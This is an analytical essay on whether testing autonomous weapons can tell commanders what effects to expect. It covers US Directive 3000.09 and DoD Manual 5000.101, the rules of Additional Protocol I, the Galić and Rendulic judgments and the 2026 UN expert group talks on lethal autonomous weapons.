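# Whether testing autonomous weapons can tell commanders what effects to expect

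## The weapons, the tests and the question

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. Such weapons are not new and do not need artificial intelligence. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), found 49 in existence. Most followed simple fixed rules and fired at objects such as incoming missiles, aircraft and radars. Almost all had a human supervisor who could intervene, and they worked mainly in places with few civilians, such as the open sea.

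The law of armed conflict requires a commander to judge, before any attack, what the weapon will do, including whom it may harm by mistake. When a person has picked the target, much of that judgment rests on what that person knows about the target, but when the weapon picks it, the commander must rely on what engineers and testers learned about the weapon months or years earlier.

Governments have started to write this reliance on testing into draft rules. The *Rolling text* (2025), drafted by a United Nations group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), would forbid using such weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects. It also lists testing, including realistic simulation, as a way for states to understand those effects. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting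 for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the agreed measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' anticipated effects. None of this is binding yet. In November the conference agreed only to work on a possible accord until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

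The most detailed public rules are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by about 3 September, and a review every year after that. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask what would offset the risks if the new version compressed testing. The definitions below are from the January 2023 version.

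### Who picks the target

The directive classifies weapons by what is left for the operator to do after activation, not by how intelligent the machine is.

An *autonomous* weapon selects and attacks targets on its own. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is a clear case. It is a loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone, that finds and destroys enemy radar transmitters. The person who launches it does not choose which one. A more recent candidate is the Russian V2U, which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes as reportedly able to perceive, select and attack targets with no operator and no radio link. CSIS considers the V2U the closest anyone has come, but says nobody has yet fielded a drone that does all of this by itself.

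An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon also selects and attacks targets on its own, but it is designed so that an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones this way, with an operator "on the loop". According to the ICRC, an operator can supervise effectively only with awareness of the situation, enough time to act, and a working link or control.

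A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, another American loitering munition, were semi-autonomous. Operators flew the weapon until its final dive, and it could keep pursuing the chosen target even if the radio link dropped.

The same hardware can move between these classes. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each Altius attack, so Just Security concludes that the drone is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous weapon, though it is capable of more autonomy. An operator who approves every target may catch some of the machine's mistakes. Without that approval, the drone is physically unchanged but relies entirely on its own sorting of targets, so tests of the drone and operator together no longer describe the system in use.

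The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on the phrase "specific target group". Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one, but a class of target or a particular model of tank does not. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered to find cover, and they hunt for single tanks that may or may not have belonged to it. The directive doesn't specify whether an operator has selected those tanks.

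Other governments define autonomous weapons differently. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" (Lundgren and Wood, 2026, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The ministry could then say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans for any. It softened the wording in 2022. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the strict definition served a political purpose. That seems likely, since the definition would have excluded even the Harpy, which does not understand anyone's intent.

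The word "lethal" has also been disputed. In September 2025 many states, including Brazil, Norway and Switzerland, told the UN group that it did not belong in the definition. One of their arguments, as summarised in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, was that lethality is an effect of a weapon and not a feature of it. The definition the group agreed a year later nonetheless covers systems capable of attacking a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood object that this still covers nearly everything, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill someone.

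CSIS would widen the definition differently, to include the software that gathers sensor data and assigns targets to many drones at once. If that software chooses the targets, a test record for any single drone does not cover target selection.

None of these disputes changes what a commander needs to know. A munition that selects a target from the vehicles in a valley poses the same problem whether or not the ministry that bought it calls it "autonomous".

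### Four kinds of testing

The directive requires verification, validation, developmental testing and operational testing, but its glossary defines none of them. Engineers still use the terms fairly consistently. A munition that has to find armoured vehicles can serve as an example.

*Verification* is checking that hardware and software meet their written specification. It produces a list of requirements, each marked pass or fail, with the evidence for the result. If the specification requires the munition to break off when it leaves its search area, engineers can feed the software positions outside that area and see whether it does. Verification can miss a danger if the specification omits something important. For example, if the specification doesn't cover bulldozers, the munition can pass every check and still attack them.

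*Validation* is checking that the system, or a simulation of it, is fit for its real use. The written specification matters less here. The inputs are the system and an account of the job: which enemy vehicles, on what ground, among what other traffic. The output is a judgment of whether the system is good enough for that job. Validation should reveal the bulldozer problem if the account of the job includes construction sites. A simulation needs its own validation, in which engineers compare its predictions with measurements from real flights. The result holds for the kinds of flight they compared.

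*Developmental testing* happens during design. Engineers test prototypes in a laboratory or on an instrumented range, where they choose the targets and conditions and vary them in a controlled way, perhaps using the same truck at noon, at dusk and under a tarpaulin. The tests reveal faults and produce measurements, such as the distance at which the seeker recognises a tank or the number of times it misidentified a truck as one. Engineers repair the faults they find, so the munition usually changes during this phase, and anyone reading the early results needs to know which version was tested.

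In *operational testing*, typical military users operate the weapon under conditions meant to resemble combat. The weapon is close to the one that troops will receive, and the crew has ordinary training, the ordinary manual and a mission. Preferably, there is also an opponent who hides, jams and puts out decoys. Testers assess whether such a unit can do the mission with such a weapon, and they look for problems that appear only when tired people use it. For example, a crew may draw the search area in the wrong place, which laboratory measurements of the seeker would not reveal.

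These four overlap rather than following in sequence. Verification and validation are goals, while developmental and operational tests are ways to gather evidence, so one day on the range can serve several purposes. The Department of Defense writes of using developmental and operational tests to "verify and validate" that a weapon's AI is robust. A bare statement that a weapon has "passed testing" therefore deserves suspicion, because it could mean that the code matches a document or that a young crew made the weapon work at night against people trying to fool it.

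### Reliability and predictability

Test results often come as a reliability figure, which measures how often a system works without failing. The ICRC insists on distinguishing reliability from predictability, which is how well one can say what a system will do in particular circumstances. It uses predictability in a narrow sense, to mean knowing the process by which the weapon works, and in a broad sense, to mean knowing the outcome of using it.

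The Red Cross illustrates this with the anti-personnel landmine. A good mine is very reliable because it goes off whenever enough weight presses on it. It is also predictable in the narrow sense, since its trigger is known. Yet the person who lays it does not know whether a soldier or a child will step on it, or in which year. Weapons like the Harpy have a milder form of the same problem. Such a weapon may home in on the right kind of radar signal every time, but its user still does not know which radar it will hit, when, or who will be nearby.

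With an ordinary artillery shell, the gunners choose the place and the moment. If 98 shells in 100 burst as they should and most land within 100 metres of the aim point, the commander can look at what is in that area and form a decent idea of the harm to expect. The shell's behaviour does not depend on what is there, so reliability and accuracy figures from the test range, together with a look at the target, provide most of the information the commander needs.

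A munition that searches ten square kilometres for armoured vehicles could have the same 98 per cent figure. In 98 flights out of 100, the motor would run, the seeker would switch on and the warhead would burst on whatever the software had picked. The figure would be as good as the shell's but far less useful, because it does not cover what the software will pick. That depends on which vehicles are in the area, which one the munition meets first, and how each one looks to the seeker from that angle in that light. A flight that hits a farmer's harvester can count as a mechanical success. The directive has a separate term for this result, *unintended engagement*, which is force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

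The ICRC argues that predictability in this broad sense depends on the weapon's surroundings, how it interacts with them and how complicated its task is, as well as on the machine itself. A weapon that behaves predictably in one place may therefore not do so in another. Users can make it more predictable by restricting the area and time in which it operates, or by choosing simpler surroundings, such as the air or the deep sea rather than a town.

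For these reasons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with the law except in the narrowest scenarios and the simplest environments. Part of its argument is very strong, but part of it reaches its conclusion too quickly. A commander may not know which vehicle a munition will strike, yet still know that it will almost certainly be a tank. Commanders who fire shells also don't know the outcome, since someone may walk round the corner while the shell is in the air. They rely on likelihoods, and the ICRC accepts that the effects of autonomous systems, too, can be described only as probabilities. A great deal therefore depends on whether testing can provide a reliable probability.

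### Three hundred trials and forty vehicles

In a hypothetical case, a commander plans to use a munition that searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks one without further approval. Under the January 2023 directive it is an autonomous weapon, because "armoured vehicles" is a class of target and no operator has selected a particular group. Testers showed it civilian vehicles 300 times, and it attacked none. The area of the planned attack contains 40 civilian vehicles.

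The useful measure is the *wrong-target rate*, the share of encounters with a protected person or object in which the weapon attacks it. In the tests, the observed rate was zero in 300 encounters. The commander needs the rate for different encounters, those the munition will have with these 40 vehicles on the day it is used.

The record alone leaves many relevant facts unknown. The testers may have used 300 different vehicles, or ten vehicles thirty times each. The 40 may be parked in a village or stuck in a column of retreating armour, and the munition may pass over each of them once, five times or never. Its software may have changed since the last trial. A munition with a broken seeker would also have attacked none of the 300, so the record means little without a matching record of the munition attacking armour. The Department of Defense makes a related point in its definition of failure,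 which is that reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level does not mean never attacking anything.

These trials also do not measure harm to civilians near a correctly chosen target. The munition may correctly choose a tank that has stopped beside a family car. Showing it civilian vehicles on a range tests whether it mistakes them for targets, but does not show how close such vehicles will be to targets in combat.

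An expectation here is a view of how likely the munition is to strike one of the 40. The commander need not be certain, but the grounds for the view must be good enough to act on when other people's lives are at stake. Does a record of 300 encounters with no wrong attack justify the commander in forming such an expectation about this attack?

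## What the law asks a commander to expect

The commander with the munition and the 40 civilian vehicles must follow rules that governments negotiated in the 1970s with bombs and artillery in mind. The main ones are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 member states. Its rules on attacks don't mention autonomy or testing. But whether an attack is lawful often depends on what the attacker expected, or on whether anyone could limit the weapon's effects, and test results are relevant to both questions.

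### The treaty rules on attacks

Article 48 sets out the principle of *distinction*. Armies must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and they may direct their operations only against military objectives. The article does not mention expectations, and a gunner who aims at a particular tank has little need for them. A searching munition instead carries a description of a target, such as the shape, heat and speed of a type of vehicle, and its commander does not pick out a particular tank. The ICRC calls this description a "target profile" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026. To direct such a weapon only against military objectives, the commander has to foresee what else might fit the profile.

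The commander also has to foresee whether those objects will be military objectives when the weapon strikes. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature, but a bus carrying soldiers to the front meets it only through its use, and stops meeting it when the soldiers get off. The ICRC therefore wants states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. This limit also makes sense for testing, because engineers can measure how well a seeker recognises a tank, but a range trial can't show whether a particular bus will still be carrying soldiers when the weapon strikes.

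Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits *indiscriminate attacks*, which are attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, use weapons that cannot be directed at one, or use weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. A related rule bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, judged by their normal or expected uses. A weapon that passes that test can still be unlawful to use in a particular attack. For example, a munition that often mistakes tractors for tanks might be acceptable in an empty desert but indiscriminate in farmland at harvest time.

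The rule of *proportionality*, in Article 51(5)(b), prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause" harm to civilians that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander must therefore predict both the harm and the military advantage before the launch, and compare them. The ICRC counts all reasonably foreseeable harm, including indirect harm, such as a hospital losing power because a strike damaged the grid. When the munition selects the target, the commander does not know exactly where or when it will strike, and the number of bystanders depends on both.

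This rule fits a family car parked beside a tank better than one that the munition mistakes for a tank. Harm to the parked car is incidental to an attack on a lawful target, whereas the car mistaken for a tank is itself attacked, although nobody meant to attack it. The difference matters because proportionality lets a commander weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and distinction does not. Under proportionality, a commander might argue that stopping an armoured column justifies a one per cent chance of hitting a civilian car. The ICRC treats this kind of mistake as a matter of distinction. In its example, someone activates an autonomous weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. That attack is indiscriminate, and no military gain would make it lawful.

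This seems right for a weapon that often makes the mistake. It is incomplete for rare mistakes, because every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing and the commander still has to count the civilians those mistakes may kill. A careful commander would therefore ask whether the munition attacks civilian vehicles rarely enough to count as directed at armour, and whether the remaining risk is excessive.

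Article 57 adds *precautions*. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. ("Verify" here means checking the target, not the software.) They must choose weapons and tactics that minimize incidental harm, refrain from attacks they expect to be disproportionate, and cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account.

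The duty to cancel an attack is hard to meet with a munition that nobody can recall, because its sensors may register a change that no person sees. According to the ICRC, designers need to let users monitor the weapon and stop it, or build in a mechanism that destroys or disables it. The commander may also have to choose a different weapon, such as a drone, if it could do the same job and its operator could look at each vehicle before attacking. Even if the munition rarely attacks the wrong vehicle, the commander therefore needs some idea of whether the alternatives do so less often, which requires comparable tests of both. If the enemy jams radio links, however, there may be no usable alternative.

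The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined Additional Protocol I, but they still have to follow customary law, the unwritten rules that states observe because they consider them binding. The ICRC finds that customary law includes counterparts to all the rules above. In its *Law of War Manual*, the guide for American military lawyers, the US Department of Defense accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as legal duties, though the US government has long disputed parts of the ICRC's account of customary law. The United States also has a treaty duty covering mines, the crudest autonomous weapons. It has ratified Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1996 treaty that bans placing a mine that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm, in almost the same words as Additional Protocol I.

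Turkey is more guarded. Just before the UN expert group adopted its report in September 2026, a Turkish delegate said for the record that the report's mandatory paragraphs apply to each state only as far as its existing obligations go, according to a UN transcript. She added that by agreeing to them, Turkey was not accepting that they are settled customary law.

### The reasonable commander

The phrase "may be expected" doesn't specify whose expectation counts. In 2003, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia answered this in the trial of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. Their test was whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

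One incident the judges considered was the shelling of a football match in the suburb of Dobrinja on 1 June 1993. About 200 people were there, including many children and many soldiers. The judges held that the attack would have been unlawful even if the gunners had known of the match and meant to hit the soldiers, because anyone in their position would have expected excessive harm to the civilians.

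The idea that judges should set hindsight aside is older. Lothar Rendulic was a German general whom an American military tribunal at Nuremberg judged in 1948. While retreating through northern Norway in 1944, he had his troops destroy homes and other buildings across Finnmark, to deny them to Soviet forces that he believed would pursue him. The pursuit he feared never came. The tribunal accepted that, looking back, one could well conclude that the destruction had been unnecessary. It acquitted him on this charge all the same, because he could honestly have thought it necessary at the time. (It convicted him of other crimes.)

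The two courts applied slightly different standards. In Rendulic's case, honest judgment was enough, while the judges in Galić's case asked what a reasonable and well-informed person would have expected. The later standard suits autonomous weapons better, since a commander can honestly believe unreliable marketing claims. Rendulic's case also concerned the destruction of property rather than the prediction of civilian deaths, so it supports little beyond the general point about hindsight.

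This way of judging has results that may look odd. If the munition attacks a school bus, the launch may still have been lawful if the commander had good evidence, from tests in similar conditions, that this was very unlikely. If another commander launches the same munition with no idea how it responds to buses, and it happens to hit a tank, that launch may have been unlawful even though no civilian was harmed.

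The ICRC argues that commanders must do everything feasible to obtain the information they need for a meaningful assessment, and must keep it up to date until the launch. Not having read an available test report is therefore no excuse. The case is harder if the report never reached the commander. If engineers knew that the munition had trouble with buses at dusk, but their warning wasn't passed on, the commander's expectation could be reasonable and still badly wrong. The commander would then have met the standard, but this would not excuse the state, which has its own duty to make sure that its forces use their weapons lawfully.

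Few commanders are statisticians, so most will rely on somebody else's certificate that the munition works, just as gunners rely on range tables they did not compile. This trust is reasonable as long as the weapon is used as the testers used it, but the certificate provides very little support outside the approved conditions of use.

Lawyers and officials sometimes summarize this standard as a "reasonable expectation" of a weapon's effects, a phrase that appears in none of the articles above. It combines the word "expected" in Article 51 with the reasonable person of the Galić judgment. The *Law of War Manual* sets a similar standard, requiring commanders to make their judgments in good faith and on the information available to them. In a 2018 paper for the UN expert group, the United States applied this thinking to autonomy. It argued that the key issue was whether machines help to carry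 out the intentions of commanders and operators, and described rigorous testing as one way to ensure that they do. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States followed in 2022 with a joint paper on principles and good practices.

These documents interpret existing duties without creating new treaty duties, and they are evidence of how some governments understand those duties. A charge against a commander would have to be that the attack was indiscriminate or disproportionate, or that the commander failed to take precautions, because having an unreasonable expectation is not a separate offence. Other governments can still argue that the interpretation is too lax.

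### Every possible strike

The ICRC has a more demanding interpretation. It argues that users of an autonomous weapon must assess in advance whether "any and all possible strikes" would be lawful, because they do not choose the exact target, place or time. This assessment would cover whoever or whatever might trigger a strike, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active.

No commander could meet this demand literally, because a munition that searches ten square kilometres for an hour has endless possible strikes. But the ICRC limits the duty to changes in circumstances that are reasonably foreseeable and relevant. In practice, a commander could sort the possible strikes into kinds, such as a tank alone in a field, a tank outside a block of flats, a tank in a column of refugees and a bus that looks like a tank. If a foreseeable kind would be unlawful, the commander has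 to shrink the area, shorten the search or use something else. Read this way, the demand is sensible. It also explains why the ICRC puts so much weight on limits of area and time, since an empty road may fill with school buses a few hours later.

Users must also understand how the weapon works, including its sensors, its target profile, its likely errors and its response to weather or enemy deception. The ICRC compares this to guided bombs, whose users need to know that a smoke screen can defeat a laser. Using an autonomous weapon without this understanding would be "tantamount to blind firing".

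Under the ICRC's reading of existing law, the question is whether the 40 civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger the munition, so the answer depends on the wrong-target rate, as it does for everyone else. Under the ICRC's proposed treaty, states could use autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, so the commander would have to call off the launch whatever the 300 trials showed.

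The ICRC's argument is weaker for swarms. It observes that predictions about a complex swarm would have to rest on probability distributions, and it finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate effects on that basis. It concludes that complex swarms that use machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. But predictions about artillery also rest on probabilities. The difficulty with swarms is that their members may interact in ways that never came up in a test, so nobody knows the probabilities. For some swarms, better testing might supply the missing evidence.

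The United States and several other military powers start from what a commander can reasonably foresee, and find less need for new limits. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It wants each state to decide what form human control takes. In a statement before the report's adoption, Turkey rejected any reading that would require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

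In *Out of the Loop* (2013), the American lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers could be lawful in a place without civilians, such as a remote desert or a distant stretch of sea. They held that the person who decides to launch must act reasonably, but the machine need not be able to make legal judgments. In *At the Crossroads of Control* (2017), Alan Schuller, then a US Marine Corps lawyer, argued that people must be able to reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with the law, but need not predict exactly what it will do. He considered it unlawful to launch a machine so unpredictable that doing so would in effect hand the decision to kill to a computer.

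According to Schuller, not knowing which tank the munition will hit does not by itself make launching it unlawful. But the commander then depends heavily on the test record, because there is little other evidence for predicting that a machine will comply with the law.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as one attack, a question Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at the Stockholm institute SIPRI discussed in a 2021 study of autonomous weapons and the law. A weapon that can strike several times may be carrying out one long attack or many short ones. In the ICRC's view, the weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a target, and all of these attacks begin when a person activates it. Similarly, several of the rules on mines apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

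Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that proportionality should be judged by the military advantage of the attack as a whole, and the United States takes the same position in its manual. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as those of radar-seeking munitions in a single raid on an air-defence system. Unrelated strikes need their own justification. If a weapon attacks vehicles for six hours and in the sixth kills a family beside a worthless old troop carrier, its user could not justify those deaths by pointing to the valuable tanks it destroyed in the first hour.

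### A duty without a number

These rules set no numerical threshold for how sure a commander must be that the target is military, what rate of wrong targets is tolerable, or how many deaths are excessive. One could conclude that the duty is empty, because a commander with 300 error-free trials and a commander with 30 could both call their expectations reasonable, and the treaty would not settle whether either was right.

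That conclusion goes too far. Criminal courts convict people "beyond reasonable doubt" without attaching a percentage to the phrase, and few people think it meaningless. A single number would also work badly here, because the tolerable rate of wrong targets depends on where the weapon is used, what the attack would achieve and which other weapons are available. A rate of one in a hundred would hardly matter in a desert without civilians, but it would be dreadful over a ring road at rush hour, where the munition might pass hundreds of cars.

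Some conduct is clearly unreasonable whatever the number. A commander may not launch a weapon without knowing what could trigger it, or ignore a known fault. A commander also may not rely on trials in open country for an attack in a town without some reason to think the results apply there.

Between the clear cases, the law offers very little help. It does not specify whether a reasonable commander would accept one wrong attack in 50 encounters or only one in 5,000. Governments disagree even about when to presume that a person is a civilian, although the Protocol explicitly requires attackers to do so in case of doubt. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that it would apply this presumption only where substantial doubt remained.

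Soldiers can live with this vagueness because they never have to write down how sure they are. But if the munition's software scores how closely each vehicle resembles a tank, someone has to set the score above which the munition attacks. Schmitt and Thurnher foresaw this in 2013 and discussed thresholds of doubt that people could adjust to the situation. An engineer or whoever writes the specification may end up choosing the number that the treaty leaves open, and the commander may never learn what it is. Even a commander who knows the number needs test results to learn how often the munition attacks the wrong target at that setting.

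The duty is flexible, but it still binds commanders. It works fairly well against those who launch an attack without knowing what effects to expect. Its serious weakness is that it works much less well against those who rely on thin evidence, because they can cite that evidence and outsiders can seldom check test results that militaries keep secret. This would matter less if the law required states to gather good evidence beforehand, but Article 36, which obliges parties to review new weapons, contains no instructions on how to test them.

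### What governments agreed in 2026

The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has been drafting a text that could fill part of this gap. Its December 2025 draft worded the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as an outright prohibition, but listed testing among the things states "should" do. It also used "should" for limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, which were meant to help users anticipate the effects. A state could therefore have accepted the whole text, done very little testing and still claimed to anticipate its weapons' effects.

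The draft of July 2026 seems to have been more demanding. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it included testing in realistic and variable environments, and it required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. But it no longer restricted the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, and the ICRC asked states to restore that restriction.

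The July wording can't be quoted as final. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, Austria complained after the group adopted its report on 4 September that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Some of the mandatory language remained at least until the final evening, when Turkey listed paragraph 32 among those that used "must". In the July draft, that paragraph contained the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit.

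The group did clarify one point about who selects the target. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded an understanding of the phrase "specific group of targets" before the adoption. That understanding makes much the same distinction as the American directive of January 2023, between a particular formation that people have selected and a general class of targets. The munition that searches for armoured vehicles therefore counts as autonomous under both.

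However, the definition raises a new difficulty for testers because it covers a "combination" of weapons and components "operating together". Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that, in a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and that these roles can change with the circumstances. It may not be possible to determine in advance which combination will make up the weapon. If so, testers may have tried a different combination from the one the commander activates, and good results for each part would not show how the parts behave together.

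The report then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, where 128 states parties decide by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers the technology. The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused even the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

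The expert group will work on that instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether to make it binding only after it has been drafted, JURIST reports. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. This process is unlikely to produce a binding rule on how to test an autonomous weapon before the end of 2028. What a commander can learn about the munition before launching it will depend mostly on the testing rules of the country that bought it.

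## Rules that require testing before a weapon is fielded

The United States publishes its testing rules in unusual detail. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to go through "rigorous" verification and validation and "realistic" developmental and operational testing. The requirement applies however the department buys the weapon, so even a small drone bought off the shelf must be tested.

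### How much confidence is enough

The testing, together with training and doctrine, has to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon meets three requirements. It must work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

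The munition's 300 trials with civilian vehicles would meet only a small part of this requirement. They provide some evidence about failures, but they don't show whether the munition stops searching when its time is up. They also provide no evidence about countermeasures, unless somebody in the trials was trying to fool the seeker.

The directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient, and it sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials. Its glossary defines minimising failures only as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

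The department is right to reject a standard that only a weapon that never fires could meet. But the directive could have set a stricter standard than "acceptable" by requiring the lowest rate of unintended engagements that a weapon can reach while still doing its job. British safety law has a roughly similar standard, which requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable.

The directive doesn't require each programme to state an acceptable error rate, though each could set its own even if a single rate for all weapons would work badly. Someone who buys a munition to search farmland can decide how often it may attack a tractor, and testers can then work out how many trials they need. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but lists this among the priorities for research.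 The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. For the AI parts, which in many new weapons pick the target, the matching duty is to write testable requirements for the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI.

### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon like the searching munition also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. For smaller programmes, formal development begins after the preliminary design review.

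At the earlier review, when there is little to test, officials check the design, a preliminary legal review and the plans for testing. They also check that the design and intended use, including the logic for selecting targets, account for risks to "non-targets". By the later review, testers must have assessed the weapon's performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not behave as intended. Officials also look for adequate training, a completed legal review and a system for monitoring changes in how and where troops use the weapon.

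The directive explicitly lists risk to non-targets only for the earlier review, when officials are looking at a design. The later review covers it indirectly, because the testing has to match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. But the directive doesn't require anyone to show officials a measured wrong-target rate, and it doesn't say what rate should make them refuse. A hurried panel could therefore approve the weapon without that figure and still comply, though a careful one would surely ask for it.

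Commanders must use each weapon consistently with its testing and certification. A version with substantially different software, targets or surroundings needs a new approval.

Four classes of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, by firing at objects;
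- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again by firing at objects;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

All four still need testing. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber weapons or unguided munitions. The exemptions for local defence make sense because even a few seconds' delay can matter there and an operator can intervene.

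The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is easier to interpret broadly, because it depends on the phrase "specific target group". One munition can qualify while another with an identical seeker and software does not, so a service may avoid the reviews by how it describes the intended use. The programme has to document its claim to an exemption, but the department's working group on autonomous weapons advises on such claims only when asked.

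In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior reviews. The duty to test remains, but a waiver removes the step at which a senior official must check that the testing happened. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver.

The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers to Congress. This is one of nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the act, many of which focus on speeding up adoption, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). A report lets members of Congress ask what evidence the deputy secretary had, but it does not replace a review and may not help the commander who receives the weapon in the meantime.

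### What the 2024 manual adds

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) turns some of these general duties into required documents. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational and live-fire testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Live-fire testing examines what damage a weapon does and how well it survives attack.

Its most useful rule requires testers to keep an independent set of data that the developers never see. Developers train the software on one set of examples, tune it on a second and share a third with the testers to measure its performance. The independent set can't share any examples with these three. It must represent real operations and include conditions unlike those in the training data. Without such a set, developers could keep adjusting the software until it passed a test they already knew.

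The programme's test strategy has to include a "data card" for each dataset, which explains where the examples came from and how people collected and labelled them. A "model card" sets out what the software can do, where it is weak and how it performed. The programme must have a plan for monitoring the system in service, and its managers must specify what would trigger new tests. Test organisations also work on the contracts so that the government gets access to the developer's training data and models. Without that access, the government has to take the company's word for much of its own record.

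The manual requires measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but lets each programme set the required values. These measures can mislead a commander who doesn't know how testers obtained them. Precision, for instance, is the share of vehicles labelled as tanks that are tanks. Suppose testers show the software 300 tanks and 300 civilian vehicles, and it labels 297 of the tanks and 3 of the civilian vehicles as tanks. Its precision is 297 out of 300, or 99 per cent. If it attacks whatever it labels as a tank, its wrong-target rate is 3 out of 300, or 1 per cent.

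If the same software searches a district with 3 tanks and 300 civilian vehicles, and performs as well on each kind as before, it will label about three of each as tanks. Its precision drops to about 50 per cent, although its wrong-target rate is still 1 per cent. A model card that lists 99 per cent precision is of little use to a commander unless it also lists the mix of vehicles in the test.

The manual also requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when the system operates outside the conditions it was built for. The ICRC has a similar concern about predictability.

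The manual's largest gap is that it does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, such as pictures marked "tank" or "lorry". The department promised to extend the manual once testing procedures for the excluded types had matured. The directive still requires testing for a swarm whose software learned by trial and error how to divide targets among its members, but its testers have much less instruction on what to produce than testers of supervised systems.

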